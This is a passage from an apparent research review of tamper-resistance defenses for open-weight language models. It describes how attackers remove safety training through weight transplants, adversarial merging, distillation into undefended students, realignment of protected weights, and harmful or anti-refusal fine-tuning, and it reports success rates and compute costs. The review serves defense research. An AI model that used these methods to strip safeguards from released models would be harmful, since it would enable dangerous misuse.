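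Even models from the same training run can be too far apart for fine-tuning changes to transfer between them. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B on math problems. The fourth checkpoint solved 64.5% of a set of school math problems before fine-tuning and 75.7% after. When they instead added the fifth checkpoint's task vector, which is the change fine-tuning made to its weights, the fourth checkpoint's accuracy rose to 72.9%, but adding the first checkpoint's vector lowered it to 27.5%. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close together and linearly connected, meaning that mixtures of their weights also perform well.

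### A transplant into the toy model

The toy model with output abx shows how a transplant can fail even when all these conditions hold. Suppose the undefended base is (0, 1), and fine-tuning moves it to (1, 1), where it gives the correct answer. The task vector is (1, 0). The defender has released (0, 0), so adding the vector gives

(0, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 0)

The output is still zero because b is zero. Fine-tuning relied on b being 1 but did not change it, so the task vector's entry for b is zero. If the attacker also copies b from the base, the result is (1, 1) and the ability returns. A transplant therefore has to include every weight that the ability needs and the defender has changed, whether or not fine-tuning changed it.

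The incomplete transplant still helps the attacker. At (1, 0), the gradient with respect to b is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches (1, 1). An evaluator who tried fine-tuning and the task vector separately would see both fail, even though fine-tuning after the transplant succeeds in one step.

The complete transplant replaces both weights, so nothing of the defended model remains. In a real network, an attacker would want to replace only a few parts and keep the defended model's other abilities.

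In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence between parts of real models. They made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, then restored different parts from the original models, usually five neighboring layers at a time. They focused on the MLP blocks, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. Each block calculates coefficients from its input and multiplies its stored value vectors by them, much as a and b multiply each other in the toy model.

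Hong and colleagues scored recovery by how closely the model's predictions returned to those of the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001, while restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers scored at least 0.8. Restoring coefficients and attention outputs together raised the score above 0.9. The stored knowledge had barely changed, but the model no longer retrieved it.

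Only the value vectors were transplanted weights. The coefficients and attention outputs were activations from the original model, and an attacker who can run the original model could use that model instead. The experiment suggests that a weight transplant would have to include the matrices that produce the coefficients, but it did not test such a transplant. The unlearning methods also had no special protection against tampering.

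*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) gives another reason to expect transplants could work against shallow unlearning. In the networks it examines, erasing a concept often left the weights close to their earlier values, and fine-tuning on unrelated material moved them back toward those values. An attacker with the original weights could undo the erasure directly.

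### What merging does to refusals

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them or adding their task vectors. It does not by itself remove refusals. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models in all ten possible pairs and reports near-zero compliance with harmful requests, averaged over the pairs. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that ordinary merges of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models gave harmful replies to between 1.9% and 24.0% of requests. These rates were similar to those of the source models or slightly lower, and one of the Mistral models had a rate of 25.0% before merging.

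The same paper shows that someone can prepare two models that look about as safe as the originals but, when merged, give harmful replies to 71.9–85.4% of requests. Testing each model separately would miss this.

Merging with an unaligned model weakens safety. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, each with its public base model. Toxicity increased as the base model's share grew. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, stayed stable, as one would expect if the training had mainly taught refusal. Neither test directly measures whether a model will help with a dangerous request.

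For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best mixture scored more than four points higher than the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability. Mixing in the base model's weights can therefore improve a model for legitimate users while weakening its safeguards.

Developers can also use such mixtures to protect safeguards. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) merge selected layers of a fine-tuned model with layers from a safety-aligned one to preserve the fine-tuned model's refusals. Transplanted layers are already trained, unlike randomly reset ones.

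### Models that resist merging

An attacker can also keep the undefended model and move the defended model's useful abilities into it. Several defenses try to stop this kind of transfer, although their designers want to protect intellectual property rather than prevent dangerous uses.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) introduced PaRaMS, which changes a model's weights without changing its outputs. It reorders neurons and rescales parts of the attention layers, with matching changes elsewhere to cancel the effect. Rosati and colleagues showed that similar function-preserving rewritings can change how quickly fine-tuning restores an ability.

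In the toy model, a defender could rewrite (1, 1) as (10, 0.1). The output is still x. But if someone averages these weights with those of another model at (1, 1), the result is (5.5, 0.55), and the output is about 3x.

Wei and colleagues used PaRaMS to protect an image model that reads house numbers, then merged it with models for six other tasks. The merged model's average accuracy was 7.1%, compared with 84.1% without protection. For a Llama 2 model that classifies emotions, protection cut accuracy after merging from 97.6% to 21.4%. When the fine-tuning had used LoRA, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 52.7%, because PaRaMS could rescale the added matrices but not reorder neurons. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that methods that preserve a model's outputs have to rewrite all its weights, so they do not suit releases that contain only a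 LoRA addition. Its method builds resistance to merging into fine-tuning instead.

An attacker who has the public base can try to undo the rewriting. In the toy model, if a is about 1 in the base, the attacker can divide the protected a by 10 and multiply b by 10. When Wei and colleagues realigned their protected model this way, accuracy after merging returned to 80.3%. Setting a random 10% of the protected weights to zero limited the recovery to 64.4% and lowered the model's own accuracy by about one point. Distillation also defeated this version.

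*Model Unmerging* (2025) reports that realignment can restore up to 95% of performance against PaRaMS, and proposes a stronger defense, MergeLock, that multiplies attention weights by secret invertible matrices. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, showed how to undo this too. If P is the secret matrix, the protected weights are

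W_protected = (W_base + τ)P

The attacker looks for the matrix T that brings W_protected × T as close as possible to W_base. Because the task vector τ is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base weights, T comes out close to the inverse of P. Multiplying W_protected by T then gives approximately W_base + τ, the original fine-tuned weights. The attacker does not need to know which defense the developer used.

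Guo and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered attention weights is no larger than τ. This is a weak guarantee, because using the base weights unchanged would give an error of exactly that size, so the evidence for the attack comes from its experimental results. The table gives the merged model's average score on the protected model's own task, over eight image tasks for ViT-B/32 and three language tasks for Qwen2-7B.

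| Model and defense | Merged without protection | Merged with protection | Merged after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, PaRaMS | 67.2% | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| ViT-B/32, MergeLock | 67.2% | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| ViT-B/32, MergeBarrier | 67.2% | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| ViT-B/32, MergeGuard | 67.2% | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| ViT-B/32, ARF | 67.2% | 4.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, PaRaMS | 49.1% | 3.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, MergeLock | 49.1% | 2.3% | 49.0% |
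| Qwen2-7B, MergeBarrier | 49.1% | 15.8% | 47.1% |

MergeBarrier also alters the structure of the MLP blocks, and realignment cannot reverse that change. Guo and colleagues used a layer transplant, replacing the altered blocks with those from the public base model. The merged model lost whatever the fine-tuning had stored in those blocks but kept most of its accuracy.

Defenses that change the fine-tuning did better. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) introduced MergeGuard, which slightly lowers the protected model's accuracy. ARF, the countermeasure by Guo and colleagues, pushes the attention weights away from the base during fine-tuning, so that the base no longer dominates them, and then applies a secret matrix. The protected models averaged 88.1% accuracy on their own tasks, compared with 88.8% without protection. ARF was the most effective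 defense, but Guo and colleagues tested it against the attack they had designed it to stop, and an attacker who knows about ARF might do better.

### What the defended model adds for an attacker

If a related undefended model is public and just as capable, the attacker can use it directly and has no reason to attempt a transplant. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about their mixtures, none of which was less safe than the public base model. A successful transplant in this situation provides little evidence of how much harm the defended release adds.

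A defended model is useful to an attacker for the abilities that its undefended relatives lack. Even neighboring versions of the same size can differ substantially in ability. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 8B scored 28.8% on a set of competition math problems, and its Llama 3.1 successor scored 50.3%. Adding the newer version's task vector to the older base gave 44.7%, which recovered about three quarters of the improvement. An attacker with an older undefended base might gain from a newer defended model in the same way. But the task vector would also carry the newer model's safety training, and Lin and colleagues did not measure how much of that transferred.

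A developer can make this route much harder by not releasing any undefended model of similar ability from the same family, including the base model. Attackers would then have to use more distant models, and the results of Rinaldi and colleagues suggest that little would transfer. This protection would last only until someone published an undefended model about as capable as the defended one.

The evidence on defended language models is still indirect. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet adversarially tested tamper-resistant algorithms against less common tampering threats. A simple transplant test would reveal little about the main research defenses, TAR, RepNoise and SEAM, because they all start from public Llama models, and copying back every altered layer would just restore the undefended model. A more informative test would transplant weights from an undefended model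 that is older or weaker than the defended one, and check whether the result combines the undefended model's harmful behavior with abilities that only the defended model had.

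## Experiments that copy a model's abilities into a new student

Distillation needs only the defended model's outputs, while transplanting weights requires an undefended related model whose weights line up with the defended model's. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), and the two can differ in size and architecture. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* (Dionicio et al., 2025) points out that even if a developer made a released model impossible to modify, an attacker might distill it into a new model that they can modify.

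### Training on another model's outputs

In ordinary training, the target at each position in a text is the actual next token. In distillation, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) sets out, the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens replace that single target. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, the loss at one position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

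KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Training lowers the average of this loss over all positions. Suppose there are three possible tokens, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The loss is about 0.099, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were identical.

A model calculates a score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for token v is q(v) − p(v). In the example, the three gradients are −0.2, 0.05 and 0.15, so a training step raises the first score and lowers the other two.

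The teacher affects this gradient only through its probabilities, so the teacher's curvature and gradients don't affect the student's training. In the toy version of SpecDef, for example, the rewritten model became unstable at a learning rate of 0.1. A student with a single weight w can copy that model's output of 1 by minimizing ½(w − 1)², which has a curvature of 1. The attacker can then train the student toward the correct answer, 2, at the same learning rate.

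By the same reasoning, a student with its own weights would not inherit SEAM's link between harmful and benign gradients, or a plateau like the one BECON aims for. Freezing or encrypting part of the model would not prevent distillation either, if the attacker can still run it. In the closest test, by Wei and colleagues, distillation defeated a version of PaRaMS, the defense against merging. No one appears to have published a test that distills a model defended with TAR, SEAM or SpecDef and then fine-tunes the student on harmful data.

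A student that starts as a copy of the defended model starts with its defense. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) found that students sharing the teacher's initial weights can also pick up traits that the teacher's outputs do not openly show. Freezing the student's first layer, which kept it from aligning with the teacher, cut accuracy on the hidden trait from 42.3% to 15.2%, about chance. The effect also disappeared when the teacher's weights had drifted too far from the shared starting point. An attacker who wants a copy without the defense or hidden traits therefore has reason to start from unrelated weights.

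### The teacher has to show the ability

Distillation can pass on an ability only if the teacher's outputs show it. In the toy model with output abx, the defended weights (0, 0) give zero for every x, so a student trained on those outputs learns to output zero. If the student has the same form and starts at (0.5, 1), distillation with very small steps takes it to about (0, 0.87). Gradient descent works again there because b is no longer zero, but distillation has given the student no information about the correct answer. The attacker still has to supply correct answers, and could have trained the student on them from (0.5, 1) without the teacher.

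General abilities, such as writing, programming and solving math problems, are the easiest to copy because a defended model can't be useful without showing them in its outputs.

Abilities that the teacher refuses to use are harder to copy, because a refusal doesn't show the student the answer. But a student may not learn to refuse if its training data include few such requests, and Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) note in *Antidistillation Sampling* that distilled models often fail to inherit safe behavior. If the student does learn to refuse, its refusals have no special protection against fine-tuning. The student will also have learned any related knowledge in the teacher's answers to harmless questions. This helps an attacker more when more of the harmful ability consists of ordinary knowledge and skill.

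If the developer has removed an ability, the teacher gives wrong or uninformative answers, and the student learns to give them too. The biosecurity version of TAR combines removal with resistance to retraining. Its outputs reveal little hazardous biology, so a student trained on them would probably lack that knowledge too, but would not resist retraining. The attacker would then have to teach it the biology from other data.

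### When the defender distills

Some models retain an ability in their weights after unlearning, even though their outputs do not show it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation copies such hidden abilities. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on one billion tokens each of English and Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model of the same size on only the English text. In a second setting, they taught a 300-million-parameter model arithmetic and aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

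Lee and colleagues first trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized student to match those outputs. All three models now behaved almost identically. They then fine-tuned each one on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and reported the best result for the attacker at each point. The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never been trained on Korean. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

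Neither an attacker nor a defender would usually have a perfect oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to make the teacher. One of them, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads the unwanted material. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The unlearned model still relearned Korean quickly, but a randomly initialized student distilled from it relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

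The student read Korean text during distillation, but its targets were the unlearned teacher's uninformative predictions, not the actual next tokens. This is good evidence that distillation copies the behavior in a teacher's outputs but not abilities that remain only in its weights. The quality of the teacher also mattered. In the arithmetic setting, the unlearning method RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt, and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 80%. After distillation, the RMU model was less robust than the MaxEnt model, though still more robust than with unlearning alone.

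The same result limits distillation as an attack. Distillation gets around defenses in the weights, but it also discards any suppressed knowledge the weights still hold. An attacker who wants the hidden Korean ability would therefore do better to fine-tune the unlearned model directly than to distill it.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

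damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.83. The damaged model then learns to match the unlearned model's outputs. A larger α made the suppressed ability harder to relearn but required more distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute.

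UNDO was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model. It made the hazardous knowledge measured by WMDP harder to relearn, but other methods balanced robustness and general knowledge about as well. Lee and colleagues suggest that they distilled too little. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data, and could not use a large α without ruining the model. They also tried an attack that slightly shrinks and perturbs the weights before fine-tuning. RepNoise resisted some of their other attacks but was much weaker against this one.

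All these tests used fine-tuning. Rewriting the students' weights without changing the function they compute might speed up their relearning too, so their slow relearning in these tests does not guarantee that they would relearn slowly for every attacker.

### Teachers built to be hard to copy

Developers can also try to make a model's outputs useless for training students. Most of this research aims to protect the intellectual property of closed models. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* calls a teacher undistillable if its students are no more accurate than a model trained independently with label smoothing. Label smoothing means training on correct answers with a little probability spread over the other options.

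*Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher," a network trained to perform almost normally while degrading any student that learns from it. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) presented two methods that improved learning from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. It also proposed a stronger defense based on these findings.

Antidistillation sampling, by Savani and colleagues, changes how a model picks each token and leaves its weights alone. The defender uses a stand-in for the student, called a proxy, to estimate how much training on each possible token would harm a student. The teacher then samples tokens with probability proportional to

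exp(ln p(v) / τ + λ × estimated harm of v)

where τ is the usual setting for randomness and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the added term is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their weights become 0.6 and about 0.66, so the second token is now slightly more likely. On math problems, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its students did worse than they had before distillation. Achieving the same effect by simply making the teacher's answers more random reduced its accuracy to 20%.

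In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that this protection depended heavily on what the attacker was assumed to be able to do. Deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers was enough to raise students above their pre-distillation level. At the defense's weaker settings, students recovered almost fully when the attacker could make twice as many queries. Libon and colleagues argue that a defender should expect at least some extra queries, because the defense also makes legitimate users ask again when an answer is wrong.

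Attackers can also keep training after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small students on outputs altered by antidistillation sampling, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Under the low and mild versions of the defense, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10% and 30%, the students almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered outputs. They also did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. A much stronger version did lasting damage to the students, but it cut the teacher's performance by 86%.

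Antidistillation sampling does not protect open weights, because the protection is in the sampling code. An attacker can run the model with different code and read the original probabilities. The same applies to the method in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which transforms a closed model's logits before users see them. An attacker with the weights can also query the model as much as their compute allows.

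A defense for open models therefore has to be part of the weights. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses an adapter, a small added module, to train an effect like that of antidistillation sampling into the teacher's logits. An attacker could remove the adapter if the developer released it separately, so the developer would have to merge it into the model. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) alters the teacher by further training. Its undistillable version of Qwen3-8B scored 68.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.5% for the original, while students distilled from it collapsed. Both methods rely on particular small students during the defender's training, so it is unclear how well the protection carries over to an attacker who chooses a different student.

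Teacher scrambling, by Dionicio and colleagues, is the method designed specifically for open language models. It trains the teacher to preserve its task performance while making the ranking of its logits useless to a student. For instance, the teacher could keep the right answer in first place and scramble the order of the others. Students of scrambled teachers did worse than models trained with label smoothing, so these teachers meet the definition of undistillable.

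That definition leaves out that a teacher can supply correct answers, because a model trained with label smoothing already has them. An attacker without correct answers could train only on the scrambled teacher's top answers, most of which should be right if the teacher is still useful.

Teacher scrambling also assumes that the attacker cannot modify the teacher. With ordinary open weights, an attacker could fine-tune the teacher to undo the scrambling before distilling it. To prevent this, the developer would need a second defense that resists fine-tuning. SpecDef is one such defense, but an attacker can undo it by splitting or merging layers.

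### What a copy costs

The amount of training needed depends mainly on how capable the student is at the start. A student with random weights has to learn everything from the teacher, which takes almost as much training as pretraining. Starting from damaged weights takes less. In the small models that Lee and colleagues trained, repairing the damage at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the original data for language and 20% for arithmetic.

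Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the same shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. Distilling it on 300 million tokens took around 7 hours on one H200 GPU. At that speed, the larger runs would need roughly 9,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, although results from such small models may not carry over. A company could easily afford this for a model with 2 billion parameters, but the cost rises steeply with size. By comparison, many of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier succeeded within 100 steps.

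Too little distillation lowers the student's quality. With only 300 million tokens, Gemma-2-2B recovered to 49% on MMLU at α = 0.25, compared with 55% originally. It reached only 37% at α = 0.35 and 25%, the level of random guessing, at α = 0.6.

Storing the teacher's outputs can also take a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and two bytes per logit, 300 million positions would fill about 77 terabytes. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) avoids this by keeping only the largest logits at each position. Keeping 50 per position, with six bytes for each logit and its token number together, would reduce the total to about 90 gigabytes. Alternatively, the student can write its own text and the teacher can score it, but *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) notes that this substantially increases the compute for each step.

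Distillation takes much less compute if the attacker starts with a public pretrained model and wants to add a particular skill. To test antidistillation sampling, Libon and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using only LoRA updates, on a 7-billion-parameter teacher's answers to 5,231 math questions. A hobbyist could do a run of this size. But it transfers a narrow skill, and the student's size and earlier training still limit what the student can do.

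### Attackers left out of the threat models

Several defenses exclude this kind of attacker by assumption. In their analysis of convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone with the resources to distill, and Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker has far less compute than pretraining takes. *Gradient Immunity* argues that an attacker with far greater resources could train or heavily repurpose a separate model, which makes protecting the released one less relevant. In their work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues define certificates that cover only attackers who fine-tune the released weights, and they describe resistance to such attackers as necessary for a more general guarantee.

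These exclusions are reasonable if copying the model costs about as much as pretraining one, and harmless if the attacker wants knowledge that never appears in the teacher's outputs. But distilling into an existing public model can cost far less than pretraining, so a threat model that treats the two alike may exclude an attack that many people can afford.

Suppose a certificate proves that fine-tuning a defended model to be harmful takes at least 10,000 GPU-hours. If an attacker can distill the abilities they need into an undefended student in 500 GPU-hours and then fine-tune the student in 5, they need at most 505 GPU-hours in total. The certificate would still be correct, but a developer who relied on it would overestimate the protection by a factor of about 20.

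## Attempts to defend against many procedures at once

Most of the defenses that failed in these experiments were trained against a single kind of attacker. Defenders can reply that training against a wide range of attackers may produce resistance that extends to attacks not included in the training. Work on adversarial examples gives this some support, since the two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not break both used adversarial training. Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as adversarial training against an attacker who changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs.

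A defense might also handle many procedures more directly, by targeting the changes they make to the weights. Any attack that keeps the network's structure amounts to a displacement, the difference between the attacked weights and the released ones. If a model still refuses after a given displacement, it doesn't matter whether the attacker produced that displacement with AdamW, Muon or random search. So if the displacements that restore harmful behavior are mostly alike, a defender could prepare the model for them by training on a sample.

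### What generalization would require

Let c(A) be what it costs procedure A to turn the defended model into one that is harmful and capable. For a family F, the attacker's cost is

m(F) = min over A in F of c(A)

Training can raise this minimum for F_train, a subset of F. Adding the remaining procedures can lower the minimum but not raise it, so resistance generalizes if m(F) is close to m(F_train).

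This requirement is stricter than generalization in ordinary machine learning, which concerns average performance on new examples. Suppose every attack in the training family takes at least 1,000 GPU-hours. Of 100 other procedures, 99 take at least 900 GPU-hours and one takes 5. The defense has generalized to 99% of the new procedures, but an attacker who finds the remaining one needs only 5 GPU-hours.

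### Reusing a long simulated attack

TAR simulates a new attack for every defense update, which makes long attacks expensive to rehearse. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a long attack once and reuses the result. Each round has two stages:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps, and store the displacement δ, called the attack vector.
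2. Make 1,000 updates to the original model with δ held fixed, minimizing α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ).

L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and α, set to 0.5, balances safety after the attack against safety before it. PATCHER simulates 4,500 attack steps over 15 rounds, while running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense updates would take 4.5 million steps.

A model with one weight illustrates the effect of the defense updates. Let the safe loss be ½(θ − 1)², and suppose a simulated attack moves θ from 1 to 0.4, so δ = −0.6. With α = 0.5, the defender's loss is lowest at θ = 1.3. The same displacement now ends at 0.7, where the safe loss is 0.045 instead of 0.18. But an attack that moves the weight twice as far ends at 0.1, where the loss is 0.405. The defense also raises the safe loss before any attack from 0 to 0.045. A large network has more freedom to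 avoid this increase, and in PATCHER's training the losses before and after the simulated attack became nearly equal.

The paper's theory explains why long simulations should help. It compares the gradient that the defender uses with the one that would best protect against the real attack. The relative error is at most about

η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

where η is the learning rate, T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term, and reusing the vector adds only a term proportional to η². However, the proof assumes that the real attacker uses plain gradient descent with the defender's own data and learning rate. It supports generalization to longer attacks but not to different procedures.

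In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful answers and math problems. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 56.0% | 18.2% | 67.5% |
| BeaverTails | 38.8% | 18.1% | 53.4% |
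| HEx-PHI | 58.6% | 26.5% | 54.8% |

Ordinary safety training, which includes no defense against tampering, was the next-best method on all three. Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse, so the large reductions partly reflect how poorly the existing defenses performed against full fine-tuning. PATCHER also did best on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the AdvBench and HEx-PHI requests.

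The size of the benefit also depends on which model judges the answers. The main results use Qwen3-Max. With four other judges, PATCHER still did best, but it reduced harmful answers by only 22–27% on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, classified 21.6% of the ordinary model's answers as harmful and 16.9% of PATCHER's.

### Where PATCHER's protection weakens

The PATCHER experiments also varied the attack's data, batch size, learning rate, optimizer, schedule, objective and trainable parameters. The next table gives results averaged over the three benchmarks, with Qwen3-Max as the judge. A negative reduction means the PATCHER model was more harmful than the ordinary one.

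| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.1% | 20.9% | 59% |
| All harmful data at the end | 44.5% | 30.8% | 31% |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3% | 44.7% | 22% |
| Learning rate 5 times higher | 79.9% | 64.4% | 19% |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% | 19% |
| LoRA, lower rank, learning rate 5 times higher | 67.5% | 61.0% | 10% |
| LoRA, higher rank, learning rate 5 times higher | 73.9% | 63.3% | 14% |
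| Preference training, loosely tied to the starting model | 46.8% | 44.6% | 5% |
| Preference training, closely tied to the starting model | 40.7% | 42.1% | −3% |
| Short training against refusals | 21.3% | 28.1% | −32% |
| Longer training against refusals | 36.5% | 29.9% | 18% |

The last four attacks finished with ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The paper gives no spread across random seeds for the varied attacks, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Doubling the learning rate removed more than half of the relative protection, although the attacker's objective and trainable parameters stayed the same.

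Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA weakened the defense only modestly further. At five times the original learning rate, PATCHER reduced harmful answers by 19% against full fine-tuning and by 10–14% against LoRA. At the original rate, the LoRA attacks rarely worked even on the ordinary model, so those results are weak evidence about the defense. The higher rate is the more realistic test because LoRA usually works best at higher learning rates than full fine-tuning.

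Preference training can teach a model to favor a harmful answer over a refusal. The PATCHER model's loss on safe answers stayed low under ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but under preference training the probability it gave to safe answers dropped sharply after 500 steps. The PATCHER paper infers that the two objectives move the weights in different directions. If so, a sample of harmful weight changes from one objective will not cover those from the other.

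The best evidence for generalization comes from attacks that change only the prompt. GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to a request, succeeded 53.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 15.0% against PATCHER. For PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, the rates were 95.5% and 53.5%. PATCHER's training had not simulated either attack, so training against changes in the weights can protect against a different kind of attack, although neither of these attacks changed the weights.

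### Attacks generated by a second network

Another way to broaden the training is to let the simulated attacker learn. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads the model's activations on a harmful request and outputs a LoRA addition designed to make the model comply. They alternate between two phases:

- With the model frozen, they train the hypernetwork to make its additions more damaging.
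- With the hypernetwork frozen, they train the model to prefer safe answers even with the additions in place. They train it on ordinary tasks with the additions removed, to preserve its usefulness.

The simulated attacker has no optimizer, learning rate or number of steps, so AntiDote makes fewer assumptions about the attack procedure than TAR or PATCHER. It can also find new weaknesses as the model improves. But it trains the model only against the low-rank additions that the hypernetwork learns to produce, which may not include every damaging one.

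Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on data that was one-fifth harmful. With AntiDote, an average of 7.4% of the models' answers were then harmful, compared with 38.6% with ordinary safety training and 29.0% with TAR. Booster, which simulates a single step, reached 9.6%, so most of the improvement did not require a learned attacker. However, Booster did slightly worse than ordinary safety training in the PATCHER experiments, which shows how much a defense's ranking depends on the test.

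AntiDote also did well against most of 52 other attacks. These included jailbreak prompts and manipulation of activations as well as changes to the weights, so the test covered fewer than 52 kinds of tampering. Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote against prompts that hid a harmful request among harmless instructions or in a hypothetical story. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that such prompts produce normal-looking activations, which a defense trained on abnormal ones can miss.

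### Defenses that try not to depend on the simulated run

Instead of simulating more steps, a defender can try to predict what happens after the simulation ends. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, do this with CLAMP. It trains the released weights so that each harmful update is smaller than the one before. If the first update has length s and each later one is at most r times as long as the last, with r below 1, the total distance can never exceed

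s + rs + r²s + … = s / (1 − r)

This limit holds even for an attack that never ends. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the attacker moves at most 0.2.

To stop the attacker, a defender has to make the limit smaller than the distance to the harmful answer, and shrinking updates alone don't guarantee that. In the one-weight example at the start, each step closed a tenth of the gap, so s was 0.1 and r was 0.9. The limit is therefore 1, which equals the distance to the harmful answer. The updates also have to keep shrinking along the whole path, but Sarker and colleagues describe the contraction as local. A higher learning rate makes the first update longer and may carry the attacker out of the region where the contraction holds. This fits the tests by Li and colleagues at Virginia Tech, whose co-authors include one of CLAMP's designers, in which CLAMP's protection dropped sharply at higher learning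 rates.

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) includes a rare test of whether a defense built against one training procedure also works against a quite different one. The method simulates one step of an attack on an image generator, then adjusts the layers that connect text to images so that the attack works badly. Zheng and Yeh tried this defense against two ways of teaching the generator a new object. DreamBooth trains some of the network's existing weights, while Textual Inversion leaves the network unchanged and trains only a representation of a new word. Sample images suggest that a defense built against either method also worked against the other.

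This carry-over is encouraging because the two methods train different parameters. But the evidence for it consists of sample pictures, and both methods minimize the same kind of loss. IMMA's protection varied even against the method it had trained on. By one measure, it reduced similarity to the target objects by an average of 36.6% for Textual Inversion and 12.0% for DreamBooth. For two of the ten objects, DreamBooth worked better on the defended model than on the undefended one.

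Some defenses simulate no particular training method. Li and colleagues describe GIFT, a 2025 defense for image generators, as not assuming a particular attack algorithm. But a defense can depend on a kind of attack without simulating it. For example, the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues relies on the attacker using gradient descent. Distribution-specific curvature control also depends on assumptions about the attack.

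### Adding LoRA to TAR

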